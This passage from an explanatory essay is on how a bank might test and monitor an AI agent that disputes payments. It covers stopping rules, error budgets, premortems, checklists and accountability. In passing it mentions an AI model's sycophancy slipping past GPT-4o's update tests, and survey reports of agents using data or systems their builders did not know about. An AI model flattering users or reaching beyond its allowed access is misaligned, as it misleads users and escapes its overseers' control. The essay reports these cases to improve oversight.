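The team has to choose a row before it sees the results. Otherwise it could run 60 conversations, find one failure, run 35 more and pass under the second row, which would give a bad agent extra chances. Repeating the whole test has a similar effect. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of a clean run of 300, but about a 40 per cent chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts with only trivial changes between them. A committee should therefore see the number of attempts as well as the final result. Each attempt also needs new cases, since the team will have fixed the failures it found in the old ones.

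### Counting failures after launch

Google's engineers describe a related rule for running systems in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). The people who build a service and the people who keep it running agree on a target, such as 99.9 per cent of requests succeeding. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the error budget, which allows 1,000 failures per million requests. While budget remains, developers can release new features as fast as they like. Once it is used up, releases stop, apart from urgent repairs, until the service is back within its target.

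The rule replaces an argument about whether the service is reliable enough with a count of failures. It also gives developers a reason to listen to warnings, because failures use up the budget that lets them release. If the bank used up its budget, it could be stopped from extending the agent to more customers or raising the value of payments the agent may dispute.

At 10,000 disputes a month, a budget of 0.1 per cent allows 10 mistakes, and an agent that made 100 a month would use it up in three days. Unlike a web server, the agent can't record its own errors, so staff would have to keep checking a random sample of disputes, as in the earlier comparison of the committee's and the tester's predictions. If they checked 500 disputes a month and stopped expansion whenever they found two or more mistakes, an agent that just met its target would trigger a stop in about 9 per cent of months, and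 one that got 1 per cent of disputes wrong would trigger one in about 96 per cent.

Like a pass rate, a single error budget counts all failures equally, so a month of good answers about opening hours can hide several wrongly closed accounts. The bank could set a separate budget for each type of failure, with a budget of zero for the worst types.

### Premortems and checklists

Somebody has to think of the possible failures before setting tests and budgets. In a premortem, a method that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed badly, and everyone writes down reasons why. Because everyone has been asked to name weaknesses, doing so doesn't seem disloyal. A tester who would hesitate to say that the launch should wait can easily write "it disputed the wrong payments" on a card.

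The evidence for premortems is weaker than their reputation suggests. In a 2007 Harvard Business Review article, Klein cited an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for it. The experiment showed that people gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they treated the outcome as certain. Whether they placed it in the past or the future made little difference. The researchers did not test whether the reasons were right.

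Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 people a university's flu epidemic plan and had them evaluate it in different ways, including a premortem, a general critique and a list of pros and cons. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most. That is useful if a team is overconfident, as the programmers in the METR trial were about AI. But the study did not show that people's confidence became more accurate, and a method that lowers confidence in every plan would also make people doubt good ones. Still, a premortem takes only an hour, so the bank loses little by running one, and it can turn the best reasons for failure into launch criteria.

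Checklists have stronger evidence and come with a clearer warning. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist makes an operating team pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves, to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared nearly 8,000 patients treated before and after eight hospitals around the world adopted it. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of serious complications from 11 to 7 per cent.

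Ontario required its hospitals to use a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted it. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, changes too small to distinguish from chance, even though the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations.

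Some surgeons suspected that Ontario's teams had ticked the boxes without having the conversations, but the data can't confirm that. Ontario's hospitals had less to gain because they began with much lower death rates, and three months is a short time to learn a new habit. The 2009 study also had no comparison group, so other improvements may have helped its hospitals. But in a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals (Haugen and colleagues, 2015), complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent as teams introduced the checklist. So a checklist can help, but a high completion rate doesn't show that it is helping.

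A bank's launch form could go the same way as Ontario's. A box marked "Known failure modes reviewed" takes a second to tick. A form with space for the three worst failing conversations, who found each one, and the date of the latest rerun is harder to fill in without doing the work. The risk officer could also rerun one of the three, chosen at random.

### Who answers for the failures

People may take these checks more seriously if they have to answer for what the checks miss. Monte Carlo's survey, as reported by Sekuj, seems to support this. Where the engineering team alone was accountable for an agent's failures, 70 per cent of builders expected to have to rebuild much of what they had already deployed, compared with 22 per cent where engineering and leadership explicitly shared accountability. In the first group, 63 per cent had found an agent using data or systems they hadn't known about,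 compared with 39 per cent in the second.

It is unclear which builders these figures describe, because Sekuj also gives 70 and 63 per cent for all the builders who said their organisation had deployed agents before its teams were ready. The figures can hardly be right for both groups. If 70 per cent of the whole group expected to rebuild, and 22 per cent of those who shared accountability with leaders did, then the figure for the rest must have been above 70 per cent, unless almost nobody shared accountability. The 70 per cent may describe builders who both deployed early and answered for failures alone, or somebody may have copied a figure into the wrong place. The summary gives no group sizes.

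The gap between 70 and 22 per cent is probably too wide to be chance, even if each group had only 15 people. But the survey can't show that sharing accountability reduces rebuilding. Leaders may be more willing to share accountability for a system that is going well. A well-run organisation may both share accountability and test its agents properly, and the testing would then explain the difference. Sekuj reports that shared accountability went with slower, more deliberate deployment, which could also be the cause. Builders who expect to take all the blame may also be more pessimistic about the same system.

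Engineers who expect to rebuild more of their system may have examined it more closely, so their expectation doesn't show that the agent is unreliable. To test whether shared accountability reduces errors, the bank could randomly choose half of its AI projects, make a senior leader jointly accountable for them, and compare the two groups on the errors customers suffer in the first six months. With 30 projects the result would be rough, but random selection would at least prevent systematic differences between the groups at the start.

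### Failures nobody thought to test

The main objection to routine checks is that they find only what somebody thought to look for. OpenAI's required tests for the GPT-4o update did not cover sycophancy, so the update passed. An independent reviewer at the bank who has never seen a customer with two similar charges could write 300 sensible test cases, none of which exposes the wrong-payment error. The rule of three would then give the committee an upper limit on the error rate that was too low.

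Random checks after launch depend less on predicting what will go wrong. Someone who compares 500 disputes with what customers asked for can catch kinds of mistakes that nobody expected. Some of those mistakes will already have affected customers, so these checks work best when the agent starts with small payments and few users. They would still miss harm that happens outside the disputes, such as when the agent persuades customers not to file one.

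Asking the people who built the system is usually the easiest way to find a fault that the tests haven't covered before launch. A reviewer could ask the tester, "Which request would you least like a customer to make on the first day?" Someone who thinks it improper to volunteer an opinion about the launch may still answer a direct question that reviewers ask everyone.

But the question can bring back some of the old pressures, because if each weakness the tester names becomes a criterion, the tester makes more work for colleagues and perhaps delays the launch. A team that writes its own criteria also has a reason to choose ones it knows the agent will meet. The reviewer can make this harder by writing some test conversations without showing them to the team, and by asking testers from other projects what has gone wrong on theirs. If the bank's mortgage assistant has confused two similar accounts,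 the reviewer can test the payments agent for the same fault before its own tester has seen it.
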